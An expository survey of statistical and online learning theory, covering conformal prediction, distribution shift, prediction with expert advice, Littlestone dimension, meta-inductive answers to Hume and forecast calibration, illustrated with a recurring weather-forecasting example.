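In 1977 Charles Stone proved that the risk of predicting by majority vote among the k nearest examples approaches the lowest possible under every P as the sample grows, provided that k also grows, but more slowly. His theorem is compatible with the result above because, although the method does badly under some P at each sample size, that P changes as the sample grows.

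The second objection is that empirical risk minimization takes two inputs, the data and a class of rules. With a class of M rules, the method's expected risk exceeds that of the best rule by at most √(ln M / 2N), which is 0.019 for 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples. The same proof shows that picking the rule with the most sample errors leads to the worst rule in the class. Nobody has found a condition under which picking the rule with the most errors beats empirical risk minimization on the same class.

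This is a convincing defence of the method, but it justifies neither the class nor the i.i.d. assumption, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. Defending those choices by appeal to past experience relies on further assumptions and raises Hume's question of why the past should be a guide at all. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that deep learning fits their account less neatly, because it is hard there to separate the method from the choice of class.

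### Exchangeable data and conformal prediction

The comparison of two half-samples in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof requires only that every division of the examples be equally probable. This holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, but so are tickets drawn from an urn without replacement, where each draw affects the next. Weather that alternates between wet and dry days is not exchangeable, because exchangeability would give all 70 orderings of four wet and four dry days the same probability.

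Conformal prediction is a method that turns this weaker assumption into a guarantee. It outputs a set of possible outcomes, such as a range of temperatures, and controls how often the set contains the true one. The common split version, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes, goes like this for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature:

1. Forecaster fits any model he likes to one part of the data.
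2. He takes 99 other days and records the distance between the model's prediction and the actual temperature on each.
3. He finds the 90th smallest of these 99 distances. Suppose it is 3 degrees.
4. For the new day, he announces the model's prediction plus or minus 3 degrees.

With the new day there are 100 distances. If the days are exchangeable, the new distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The range therefore contains the true temperature with probability at least 90%, however bad the model is and whatever the distribution. For n recorded distances and a target of 1 − α, Forecaster uses the distance whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

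A bad model still has the guaranteed coverage, but its ranges are wide. The guarantee is only an average. If 80% of days are calm and 20% stormy, ranges that contain the outcome on every calm day and on half of the stormy ones have exactly 90% coverage overall, but only 50% for someone who goes out only in storms. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which a gambler can bet against as the data arrive.

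### When the distribution changes

Both guarantees apply to new data only if the new data resemble the old. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, lists the usual ways this condition fails. In covariate shift, the distribution of x changes but the probability of y given x does not, as when a weather model is moved to a stormier coast. In label shift, the share of wet days changes, but wet days and dry days each look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes. A method can transfer only if some relation connects the training data to the data it is used on, and the theory must state that relation.

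Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound for a rule trained on one distribution and used on another:

error in use ≤ training error + joint error + discrepancy.

The joint error is the smallest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule in the class achieves. The discrepancy measures how much more often the chosen rule disagrees with each other rule in the class on the new values of x than on the old ones.

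Suppose that it rains on alternate days from 1 January and that x is the day of the month. In January it rains on odd dates. But 31 January and 1 February are both odd, so in February it rains on even dates:

| Rule | Error in January | Error in February | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rain | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Never rain | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Rain on odd dates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain on even dates | 1 | 0 | 1 |

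Forecaster learns the rule "rain on odd dates" in January. Its training error is 0, the joint error is 0.98 and the discrepancy is 0.02, so the bound allows an error of 1 in February, and the rule is wrong every day that month. The bound is exact here, but Forecaster can't use it in advance because the joint error depends on February's weather. He can estimate the discrepancy from February's dates alone, but, as Stavropoulos notes, nobody can estimate the joint error in general without outcomes from the new distribution.

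Stavropoulos also proves that Forecaster can remove the training error from the bound, up to an arbitrarily small term, by training his predictor differently. For each rule in the class, the predictor should disagree with that rule on the new data at most slightly more often than the rule erred in training. If the new data has the same distribution as the training data and the best rule errs 10% of the time, the joint error is 20%. The old bound is then 30% and the new one is 20%, which is still twice the best rule's error.

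Another line of work lets the learner decline to predict. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes two versions. In PQ learning, the classifier may abstain on individual cases that look unlike the training data. In TDS learning, the learner either accepts the whole new data set and guarantees a low error or rejects it. Efficient algorithms exist for TDS learning that assume nothing about the new distribution, though they need a well-behaved training distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends them to broad classes of regression problems, and its algorithms run about as fast as ordinary learning when the training data are bounded.

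These learners protect Forecaster against unfamiliar values of x, but they can't warn him about the change in February. Under the standard definition, the learner has to accept whenever the new x's have the same distribution as the old ones, even if y now depends on x differently. Its error guarantee also includes the joint error as an extra term.

Conformal coverage can change when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the ranges contain the outcome on every calm day and on half of stormy days. If 20% of days are stormy, coverage is 90%. If that share rises to 60%, coverage falls to 40% + 30% = 70%. If it falls to 5%, coverage rises to 97.5% and the ranges are wider than they need to be for 90% coverage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes both undercoverage and overcoverage.

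Forecaster can correct for covariate shift by reweighting the recorded distances. Stormy days have become three times as common and calm days half as common, so Forecaster gives them weights of 3 and 0.5 and takes the 90% point of the weighted distances. Forecaster must know the new shares, and storms must be as hard to predict as before. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) surveys similar corrections for label shift and time series, and methods that guard against the worst case among a range of shifts. Each method replaces exchangeability with another assumption or with a limit on how much the data may shift.

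*CURE-OOD* (2026) tested how well models predict patients' survival from medical scans when scanner settings change. The loss in performance depended on which setting changed and which outcome the model was predicting. For one outcome, the performance score fell by 0.04 to 0.06 under three of the changes but by only 0.001 when the thickness of the image slices changed. For three other outcomes, which had fewer recorded events to learn from, the score often fell by more than 0.1.

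*From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) shifted the inputs of graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected items, by five standard deviations. The model with the largest capacity fitted the original distribution very well, but this did not prevent its squared error from rising 48-fold after the shift. Few real shifts are that extreme, and the error varied widely, with an average of 165 and a reported spread of 123.

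Some methods do transfer to data unlike their training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of language models to detect when they had mixed up which fact belonged to whom, and then froze it. On all six models, it detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material was new. When two of these changed at once, it kept its advantage on five of the six. These shifts were mild and designed by the researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle changes that nobody anticipated.

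*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) deliberately produced a failure in a language model that could follow either of two policies, Alice or Bob, using two data sets with the same underlying questions. Training by reward on Bob's data set raised accuracy there and reduced it to 0% on Alice's. The model had learned to always select the Bob policy, though it had not lost the ability to answer the questions. Testing it on a fresh sample of Bob's questions, however large, would have shown only the improvement.

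## Competing with a pool of experts, 1950s to 2026

A rule that does well in January may fail in February, and theorems about shifting distributions help only if someone can bound the shift in advance. The expert-advice approach needs no such bound because it compares Forecaster only with experts who forecast the same sequence and so face the same shift.

In each round, N experts announce forecasts, Forecaster sees them and announces his own, and Reality then picks the outcome. An expert may be a person, a formula or a rule such as "rain on odd days", since the theory uses only the forecasts. From here on, N is the number of experts and T is the number of rounds. Forecaster wants his regret against the best expert to grow more slowly than T, so that his average loss approaches that expert's.

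### Hannan and Blackwell

The obvious method, copying whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far, can do worse than every expert. Suppose there are two experts, one who always says 0 (dry) and one who always says 1 (rain), and Forecaster copies the first when they are tied. It rains on alternate days, starting with day 1. Forecaster says 0 on day 1 and is wrong. The second expert now leads, so Forecaster says 1 on day 2, which is dry. The experts are then tied again and the cycle repeats. After eight days Forecaster has been wrong eight times and each expert four times.

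This method is empirical risk minimization, repeated every round. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) traces the knowledge of this failure to the statistician James Hannan in 1957. The method fails because a single outcome can reverse Forecaster's choice. Hannan fixed this by adding a random number to each expert's total before picking the smallest. If the random numbers are much larger than one expert's lead, Forecaster picks each expert about half the time, and on alternating rain he expects to lose about 1/2 a round, like the experts. The random numbers must also be small enough not to hide a real difference in quality, and a size of about √T meets both requirements. Hannan proved that the average regret then tends to 0 against any opponent.

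David Blackwell reached the same result from a theorem he published in 1956 about games with several payoffs at once. The theorem identifies the regions that a player can force his average payoffs to approach. If the payoffs are Forecaster's regrets against each expert, Forecaster aims for the region where no regret is positive. To do this, he announces a weighted average of the experts' forecasts, where each expert's weight is Forecaster's regret against that expert so far, or 0 if that regret is negative.

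The strategy works for any convex loss, such as absolute or squared loss, because the loss of an averaged forecast is then at most the average of the losses. With Blackwell's weights, the weighted average of the new regrets in each round is therefore at most 0. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the sum of the squares of the positive regrets then grows by at most N a round. After T rounds this sum is at most NT, so no single regret exceeds √(NT). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 3,162, or 0.32 a round. This is a weak guarantee, since always forecasting 1/2 gives an absolute loss of only 0.5 a round.

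### Exponential weights

Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1980s. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm handles experts who predict only 0 or 1. Each of the N experts starts with a weight of 1. Forecaster sides with the experts who have more weight in total, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. Whenever Forecaster errs, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. An expert with m mistakes still has a weight of 1/2ᵐ, and the total can't be less than that, so Forecaster makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes. If one of 1,000 experts is perfect, Forecaster makes at most 24 mistakes.

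The factor of 2.41 can be reduced, but not below 2 if Forecaster must say 0 or 1 and his method is deterministic. An opponent who always contradicts him makes him wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two constant experts is wrong in at most T/2. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Forecaster avoids this limit by hedging, which requires forecasts between 0 and 1.

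Vovk generalized the weighting scheme to other losses in 1990. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire later stripped the problem down to dividing a stake among N options with arbitrary losses. They called their algorithm Hedge, and from it they derived AdaBoost, a method for combining many weak classification rules into a strong one. The method common to all this work is exponential weights:

1. Forecaster gives every expert a weight of 1.
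2. In each round he announces the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
3. After the outcome, he multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is that expert's loss in this round and η is a positive number, the learning rate.

An expert with total loss L therefore has a weight of exp(−ηL). For convex losses between 0 and 1, Forecaster's total loss satisfies

Forecaster's loss ≤ best expert's loss + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

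The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N and ends no lower than the best expert's weight, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. So the logarithm of the sum falls by at most ηL* + ln N.

The sum must also fall whenever Forecaster loses. In each round it is multiplied by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts. An inequality of Hoeffding's bounds this average by exp(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the weighted average of the experts' losses. Because the loss is convex, m is at least Forecaster's own loss in that round. Over T rounds, the logarithm of the sum therefore falls by at least η × (Forecaster's loss) − η²T/8. Combining the two estimates gives

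η × (Forecaster's loss) − η²T/8 ≤ ηL* + ln N,

and dividing by η gives the bound.

A small η makes the term (ln N)/η large, because Forecaster is slow to drop bad experts. A large η makes ηT/8 large, because he overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), at which the two terms are equal and

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. The regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a round. This bound is a seventeenth of the one for Blackwell's weights.

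Forecaster must know T to set η this way. If he doesn't know it, he can lower η as the rounds go by. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose argument about induction comes at the end of this section, uses a version that guarantees a regret of at most 1.77 × √(ln N / T) per round, which is 0.047 in this example.

### The same number from two promises

The same figure of 0.019 appeared earlier under the i.i.d. assumption, where empirical risk minimization with 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples has an expected risk at most √(ln 1,000 / 20,000) above that of the best rule. The two formulas are identical, so dropping the assumption about the data does not seem to weaken the guarantee.

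The two bounds guarantee different things, however. The i.i.d. bound limits how much worse than the best rule Forecaster should expect to do on new examples. It is an average over samples, so an unlucky sample can lead to a rule that does worse than the bound. The regret bound holds for every sequence, but it covers only the 10,000 rounds already played, including the early ones, when Forecaster did not yet know which experts to trust. If he froze his weights after the last round, the bound would not cover round 10,001.

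Each guarantee is also relative to a best member. In the i.i.d. case, this is the rule with the smallest true risk, whereas the best expert is the one who did best on this sequence, perhaps by luck. If all 1,000 experts forecast badly, Forecaster may too.

No method can do much better in general. If Reality tosses a fair coin for each outcome, and each expert tosses his own coin to choose between 0 and 1, Forecaster's expected absolute loss is T/2 whatever he does. Each expert also expects to lose T/2, but his actual total varies with a standard deviation of (√T)/2, and the best of N independent experts will lose much less than the average. For large N and T the gap is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or √((T/2) ln N), which equals the upper bound. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation is 50 and the luckiest expert typically beats the average by about 162. So no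 strategy can guarantee a regret much below 162, and exponential weights guarantees at most 186.

### Why logarithmic loss costs only ln N

The lower bound is for absolute loss. Under some other losses, the bound on Forecaster's excess loss over the best of N experts does not grow with the number of rounds. The simplest of these is logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that Forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If Forecaster gave the event probability p, the loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

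Logarithms turn products into sums, so an expert's total log loss is −ln of the probability he gave to the whole sequence. Suppose Forecaster treats the experts as N hypotheses with equal prior probabilities and forecasts by Bayes's rule. The probability he gives to any sequence is then the average of the N probabilities the experts give it. An average of N positive numbers is at least 1/N of the largest. Taking logarithms,

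Forecaster's loss ≤ best expert's loss + ln N.

This is exponential weights with η = 1. With 1,000 experts, its total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, regardless of the number of rounds.

On the eight alternating days, let one expert always forecast 1/2 and another forecast 0.9 on odd days and 0.1 on even days. The mixture starts with equal weights:

| Day | Weather | Weight of the alternating expert | Mixture's forecast of rain | Mixture's loss |
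|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 2 | dry | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 3 | wet | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 4 | dry | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 5 | wet | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 6 | dry | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 7 | wet | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 8 | dry | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The mixture loses about 1.53 in total, compared with 0.84 for the alternating expert and 5.55 for the constant one. The regret is 0.68, just under the limit of ln 2 = 0.69, and most of it comes from the first three days. If the pattern had been reversed, with dry odd days, the alternating expert would have lost 18.4, the constant one still 5.55 and the mixture 6.24.

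Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm extends this trick to other losses, as Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues describe in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*. The weights are the same as in exponential weights, but Forecaster does not simply average the forecasts. For each possible outcome, he calculates the mix loss,

−(1/η) × ln(weighted average of exp(−η × expert's loss)).

Forecaster then looks for a forecast whose loss is no greater than the mix loss, whichever outcome occurs. If he can find one in every round, his regret is at most (ln N)/η. This is because the mix loss measures exactly how much the sum of the weights shrinks in each round, so the mix losses add up to at most the best expert's loss plus (ln N)/η. The earlier bound's extra term, ηT/8, came from Hoeffding's inequality, which this argument doesn't use.

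A loss is η-mixable if, for any expert predictions and weights, some forecast has a loss no greater than the mix loss whatever the outcome. Logarithmic loss is 1-mixable and squared loss is 2-mixable, so under squared loss a forecaster with 1,000 experts can keep its total loss within about 3.45 of the best expert's. Absolute loss is not mixable for any η. Suppose one expert predicts 0, another predicts 1, and their weights are equal. The mix loss is then the same for both outcomes and below 1/2. But the absolute losses of any forecast p are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, so they cannot both be below 1/2. Under squared loss with η = 2, the forecast 1/2 has a loss of 0.25 for either outcome, which is below the mix loss of 0.283.

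For absolute loss, the Aggregating Algorithm gives a bound that multiplies the best expert's loss as well as adding to it. With η = 1, Forecaster's loss is at most 1.32 times the sum of the best expert's loss and ln N. If the best of 1,000 experts loses 10 in total, Forecaster loses at most about 22, far less than the 196 allowed by the earlier bound, which adds 186 to the best expert's loss. If the best expert loses 4,000, the new bound is about 5,300, much weaker than the earlier bound of 4,186.

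Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, state that the (ln N)/η bound is optimal in the sense that no strategy can guarantee it if the loss is not η-mixable. The same bounds follow from a betting strategy for Skeptic, which a later section covers.

Forecaster can give the experts unequal starting weights. If expert i starts with a share wᵢ of the weight, ln N in the bound becomes ln(1/wᵢ). This allows an infinite list of experts, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the guarantee is weaker for experts further down the list. Under log loss, Forecaster's total loss can exceed the 20th expert's by at most 13.9.

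### Thresholds against a hostile Reality

A list of experts can be infinite, but many classes of rules are uncountable, so no list can include every rule. The threshold rules of the previous section, which predict rain when the air pressure is at most a, have one rule for every real number a. Their VC dimension is 1, so they are about the easiest infinite class to learn from i.i.d. data, but they cannot be learned when Reality chooses the pressures.

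Suppose the pressures are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Reality shows x = 1/2, waits for Forecaster's prediction, and announces the opposite. If she announces rain, the true threshold must be at least 1/2, so she shows 3/4 next. If she announces a dry day, the threshold must be below 1/2, so she shows 1/4. She continues this way, always showing the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that fit the outcomes so far. Forecaster is wrong in every round, yet some threshold rule agrees with every outcome.

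Randomizing his predictions doesn't help Forecaster, because Reality can choose each outcome by tossing a fair coin and then show the appropriate midpoint. Forecaster expects to be wrong in half the rounds, while the best threshold is never wrong, so his expected regret is T/2.

Littlestone's 1988 theory measures how long Reality can continue this. It uses a tree of questions in which the value of x in each round depends on the earlier outcomes. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the greatest depth of a complete tree such that every path of answers agrees with some rule in the class. If all the questions must be fixed in advance, this depth is the VC dimension. For N rules the Littlestone dimension is at most log₂ N, since one of the answers to each question leaves at most half of the remaining rules. For thresholds on a continuous scale it is infinite. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression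 with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) gives the general result that a class of 0/1 rules is learnable online if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

Reality's attack on thresholds can continue indefinitely only if readings have unlimited precision. If a barometer reads from 950 to 1,050 hectopascals in steps of 0.1, there are 1,001 possible readings and 1,002 different threshold rules, and Reality can force only nine mistakes before she runs out of thresholds. The number of forced mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible readings, so forcing twenty would take about a million distinct readings. The infinite dimension is therefore less of a problem than it sounds for a single measured quantity. For classes with many inputs, however, the dimension can be very large even at finite precision.

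### Opponents of intermediate strength

Real data are seldom i.i.d., but they are also seldom chosen by an adversary with exact control over every x. Several researchers have therefore studied a Reality with limited control over x. In the most common model, a smoothed adversary must draw x at random in each round. She may choose a new distribution each time, using everything that has happened so far. She cannot concentrate it too much, because no event may have a probability more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed base distribution μ. The outcomes y can still be anything.

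If σ = 1, she has to draw every x independently from μ. As σ falls towards 0, she becomes as free as before. Suppose μ is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1. Her attack on thresholds works at first, because she can draw x from any interval at least 0.1 wide. But once the thresholds that still fit the data occupy only a thousandth of the range, x falls among them at most 1% of the time, and otherwise the past data already determine the answer.

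According to Voitovych and colleagues, an extensive literature shows that every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable in this model for every σ above 0. But most efficient algorithms need to sample from μ, which nobody knows in practice. In 2024 Adam Block and others showed that plain empirical risk minimization works without knowledge of μ, but only when some rule in the class predicts the outcomes correctly, up to noise. Moïse Blanchard's 2025 algorithm needs neither that condition nor knowledge of μ, but it was designed without regard to computing time.

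Exponential weights keeps one weight for each expert, so its computing time grows with the number of experts. A million weights are manageable, but a class with many parameters has far too many rules to list. Software for fitting a rule to past data is fast in practice, so researchers look for algorithms that only need to call it. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that such software does not make the problem tractable against an unrestricted Reality, even for a finite class.

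Voitovych and colleagues (October 2026) solve the smoothed case with a single call per round. In each round, Forecaster adds fresh Gaussian noise to every past outcome, coded as +1 or −1, finds the rule that best fits the noisy record, and uses it for the next prediction. The method adapts Hannan's 1957 idea by adding noise to the data instead of the totals. For a class of VC dimension d, the expected regret is about d√(T/σ), up to constants and logarithmic factors, which is optimal in T and σ but too large by a factor of √d. Forecaster doesn't need to know μ, σ or T. Exponential weights appears only in the proof, which shows that the noisy method makes almost the same predictions as exponential weights over a finite set of representative rules.

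Chen and Yu treat forecasts under squared loss. They achieve a regret of about √(CdT), where C is 1/σ and d is now a version of the VC dimension for numerical forecasts. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for linear rules. Their analysis explains why regret under squared loss, which is only (ln N)/2 with N experts, grows like √T here. Their experts follow a standard rule for choosing a function that fits their own past predictions, except in certain rounds, where they make a prescribed prediction. An expert with many exceptions starts with a tiny weight. An expert may need about √(CdT) exceptions to imitate the best function in the class, and the logarithm of his starting weight reflects that number.

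For linear rules, they find that regret grows like √T if x has at least two dimensions and its distribution can vary even slightly (C above 1). Regret grows only like ln T if x has one dimension or is i.i.d. (C = 1). The algorithm is only a proof of what is possible, since it already has about 17 trillion experts with ten rounds.

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies the more general question of which sets of distributions Reality can use while Forecaster can still learn a given class. Its results recover the known bounds for smoothed adversaries up to logarithmic factors. These models all restrict Reality again, so they lie between the expert-advice and Reality-based approaches. The assumption is weaker than i.i.d. but harder to check, because σ limits the distributions themselves and Forecaster sees only one draw from each.

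### From regret back to i.i.d. risk

A regret bound holds for every sequence, so it also holds for i.i.d. data, where it gives a guarantee about future examples too. Suppose an online method runs on T i.i.d. examples. Its rule before each example depends only on the earlier ones. Since the next example is a fresh draw, the rule's expected loss on it equals the rule's expected true risk.

Summing over all rounds shows that, in expectation, the average true risk of the T successive rules equals Forecaster's average loss. That loss is at most the best expert's average loss plus regret/T. The best expert in hindsight does at least as well on the sample as the rule with the smallest true risk. So the average expected risk of the successive rules exceeds the smallest true risk by at most regret/T.

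To get a single rule, Forecaster averages the forecasts of all T rules. If the loss is convex, the risk of this averaged rule is no greater than the average risk of the T rules. If the loss is not convex, he can pick one of the T rules at random. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 examples, the excess risk is at most 0.019, the same bound as for empirical risk minimization. Under squared loss, the Aggregating Algorithm's regret of 3.45 gives an excess risk of 0.00035.

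The method also gives a confidence statement without a union bound over the rules. Forecaster makes each prediction before seeing the outcome, so each new value of (true risk − actual loss) has an expected value of 0 given the past, and the running total is a martingale. Hoeffding's inequality for martingales then shows, with 95% confidence, that the averaged rule's true risk is at most 0.012 above Forecaster's average loss over the 10,000 rounds.

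The conversion works in only one direction. For example, threshold functions are easy to learn from i.i.d. data, but no online method can compete with all of them against an adversarial Reality.

### An answer to Hume?

Regret bounds make no assumption about the future, which makes them useful in the philosophical debate over induction, the projection of past patterns into the future. Hume had argued that the past success of induction cannot justify it, since that argument is itself inductive. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) recounts how Wesley Salmon showed that such an argument is empty by using it to defend counter-induction, which predicts the opposite of what induction does. On that reasoning, because counter-induction has always failed, it will succeed next time.

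In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach tried a weaker defence of induction. He accepted that we cannot show that induction will succeed, but argued that we might still show that it will succeed if any method does. He reasoned that induction finds stable frequencies if nature has them, and wrongly thought that every method fails if it has none. A sequence with no limiting frequency can be perfectly predictable, and nobody can rule out in advance a clairvoyant who sees the future.

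Schurz proposes applying induction to methods, which he calls meta-induction. Forecaster keeps a record of every available method, including the clairvoyant's, and weights the methods by their past success. If the clairvoyant keeps predicting correctly, the weight shifts to the clairvoyant. The first step of the argument is the regret bound, which holds without any assumption about nature and guarantees that meta-induction does nearly as well in the long run as the best available method. The second step is empirical. Scientific methods have so far predicted better than the alternatives, so meta-induction now favours them. The argument avoids Hume's circle because the first step is pure mathematics.

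The no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all sequences with equal weight, do not refute this. Meta-induction is guaranteed not to do much worse than the best method on any sequence. Equal weighting gives total probability 0 to the sequences on which any given method, however good, does better than chance in the long run.

Sterkenburg accepts the first step but finds that the second needs more support than Schurz gives it. A forecaster can favour science without following it. If science has ten times the weight of each of 999 rivals, it still has only about 1% of the total, and the rivals together could outvote it. Under exponential weights with η = 0.074, the value for 10,000 rounds, science needs a total loss about 93 below that of every rival to hold half of the weight. Most people would probably grant science such a lead over horoscopes, but that is a substantial factual claim. Sterkenburg's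 other reservation is that the argument at best justifies following science in the next round, because the weights would shift if a rival began to predict better. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds by trying to extend the justification from single predictions to general claims.

The most mathematical objection is that the theorem covers only a fixed, finite pool of methods, but people invent new ones. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that still holds as the pool expands. A guarantee of matching the existing methods gives little reason for confidence if someone can later propose a better one.

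Schurz replies that the optimality theorem extends to pools that grow without limit, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The bound on regret per round is about √(ln N / T), which tends to 0 if N grows like T² or T¹⁰⁰. If N doubles every round, the bound does not shrink, because ln N is proportional to T. Schurz has since extended the theorem to infinite sets of methods, provided the number of groups of methods that make the same predictions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

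Chernov and Vovk's paper also accommodates newcomers by letting experts sleep. A sleeping expert makes no forecast, and Forecaster's regret against an expert counts only the rounds when that expert is awake. Under a mixable loss, the regret bound against every such expert is still (ln N)/η. A method invented in round 5,000 can be treated as an expert who slept until then. It gets no credit for how well it would have done in earlier rounds, which is sensible because anyone can design a method that fits the past perfectly.

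The reply deals with the growth of the pool, but choosing what goes into it is harder. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, uses methods modelled on a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, which agree with ordinary induction up to now and depart from it at some later time. These methods have the same record as induction, so meta-induction gives them the same weight. Bakshi concludes that the meta-inductive argument does not single out induction even for the next prediction.

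Alternating rain illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the pool also includes a second expert who matches the alternating expert through day 8, forecasting 0.9 on odd days and 0.1 on even days, and then swaps the two forecasts. If the two experts start with equal weight, they still have equal weight after eight days. For day 9, the original expert forecasts 0.9 and the second forecasts 0.1, so a mixture of the two forecasts 0.5, despite eight days of perfect alternation. The regret bound still holds, because the mixture's total log loss will be within ln 2 of that of whichever expert turns out to be right, but the bound does not justify expecting rain on day 9, as it was supposed to.

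Schurz would exclude such twins because they are more complex than the methods they imitate. Bakshi replies that excluding them gives them a weight of zero and so assumes that they cannot be right, which is the kind of assumption about the world that the argument was meant to avoid. Bakshi seems right. A middle course is to give the twin a starting weight of 1%. The forecast for day 9 is then 0.89, and if the twin turns out to be right, Forecaster's regret against the twin under log loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. The theory limits how much loss a preference for simple methods can add, but leaves open whether the preference is justified.

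## Calibration against any sequence, 1982 to 2026

The value of a regret bound depends on which experts are chosen for comparison. Calibration instead compares the forecasts directly with the outcomes. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In 1982 it seemed that a rational forecaster would automatically be calibrated. By 1985 calibration seemed impossible, but in 1998 two researchers published a proof that a forecaster can achieve it on every sequence by randomizing his forecasts.

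### A Bayesian's confidence in himself

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) is about a coherent Bayesian, whose degrees of belief form a single probability distribution Π over everything he might ever observe. Each evening he forecasts tomorrow's rain by its conditional probability under Π, given all he has seen. Someone else then decides whether tomorrow is a test day, using any information available that evening, including the forecast. Dawid proved that if the number of test days grows without limit, the difference between their average forecast and their share of wet days tends to 0 with probability one under Π. Calibration is the case where the test days are chosen by their forecasts, such as all days with forecasts between 25% and 35%.

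The proof uses a martingale. Under Π, the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of 0 given the past, and its variance is at most 1/4. The martingale is the running total of these differences, with the difference on the nth test day weighted by 1/n. Its variance never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and by a standard lemma the plain average of the differences then tends to 0.

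But Π is the forecaster's own opinion, so the theorem shows only that he is certain he will be calibrated. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure of rain on every odd day and dry weather on every even day. Such a person is coherent, but Kadane expected the forecasts to fail within days.

Dawid found the theorem disturbing. Suppose that each evening the Bayesian names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. Under Π, the daily outcomes are then independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds his figure on 80 of the first 100 days, which had a probability below one in a billion, he must still give probability 1/2 to its exceeding his figure on day 101. If he shifts his forecasts to correct for his record, he is no longer following Π. The Bayesian also gives probability zero to his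 own miscalibration. This breaks what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen.

Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own beliefs as he would a computer program for medical diagnosis, relying on them until their record discredits them. If an event chosen in advance has a probability near zero under Π and happens anyway, he should revise or replace Π, even though this is incoherent. This applies Cournot's principle to one's own opinions. Kadane objected that no finite record contradicts a statement about a limit, and that nobody could write down Π, since it would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology. Dawid left open the possibility, which he thought doubtful, that some Π might take such good account of its own record that it would be calibrated on every sequence.

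### An opponent who reads the forecast

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled this out. In Oakes's argument, Reality decides whether it rains by tossing a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The probability of rain is the forecast plus 1/2 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 1 minus the forecast if it is higher. It therefore rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. The probability of rain never equals the forecast, so any forecast that Forecaster keeps using will fail to match how often it rains on the days he uses it.

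In a published comment on this note, Dawid replaced the coin with the opponent who always contradicts the forecast. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) traces that argument back at least to Putnam in 1963.

Suppose Forecaster announces the share of wet days so far, starting from 1/2, and the opponent makes every odd day dry and every even day wet. Forecaster then says 1/2 on every odd day and less than 1/2 on every even day. Over time, his forecasts approach 1/2 and half of the days are wet, so the forecasts look very well calibrated when rounded to the nearest percent. But he fails a test that separates forecasts of 1/2 or more from lower ones, because it rains on 0% of the days in the first group and 100% of the days in the second. The failure depends on the sharp boundary between the groups, and a deterministic Forecaster can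 pass if the tests have to change continuously with the forecast.

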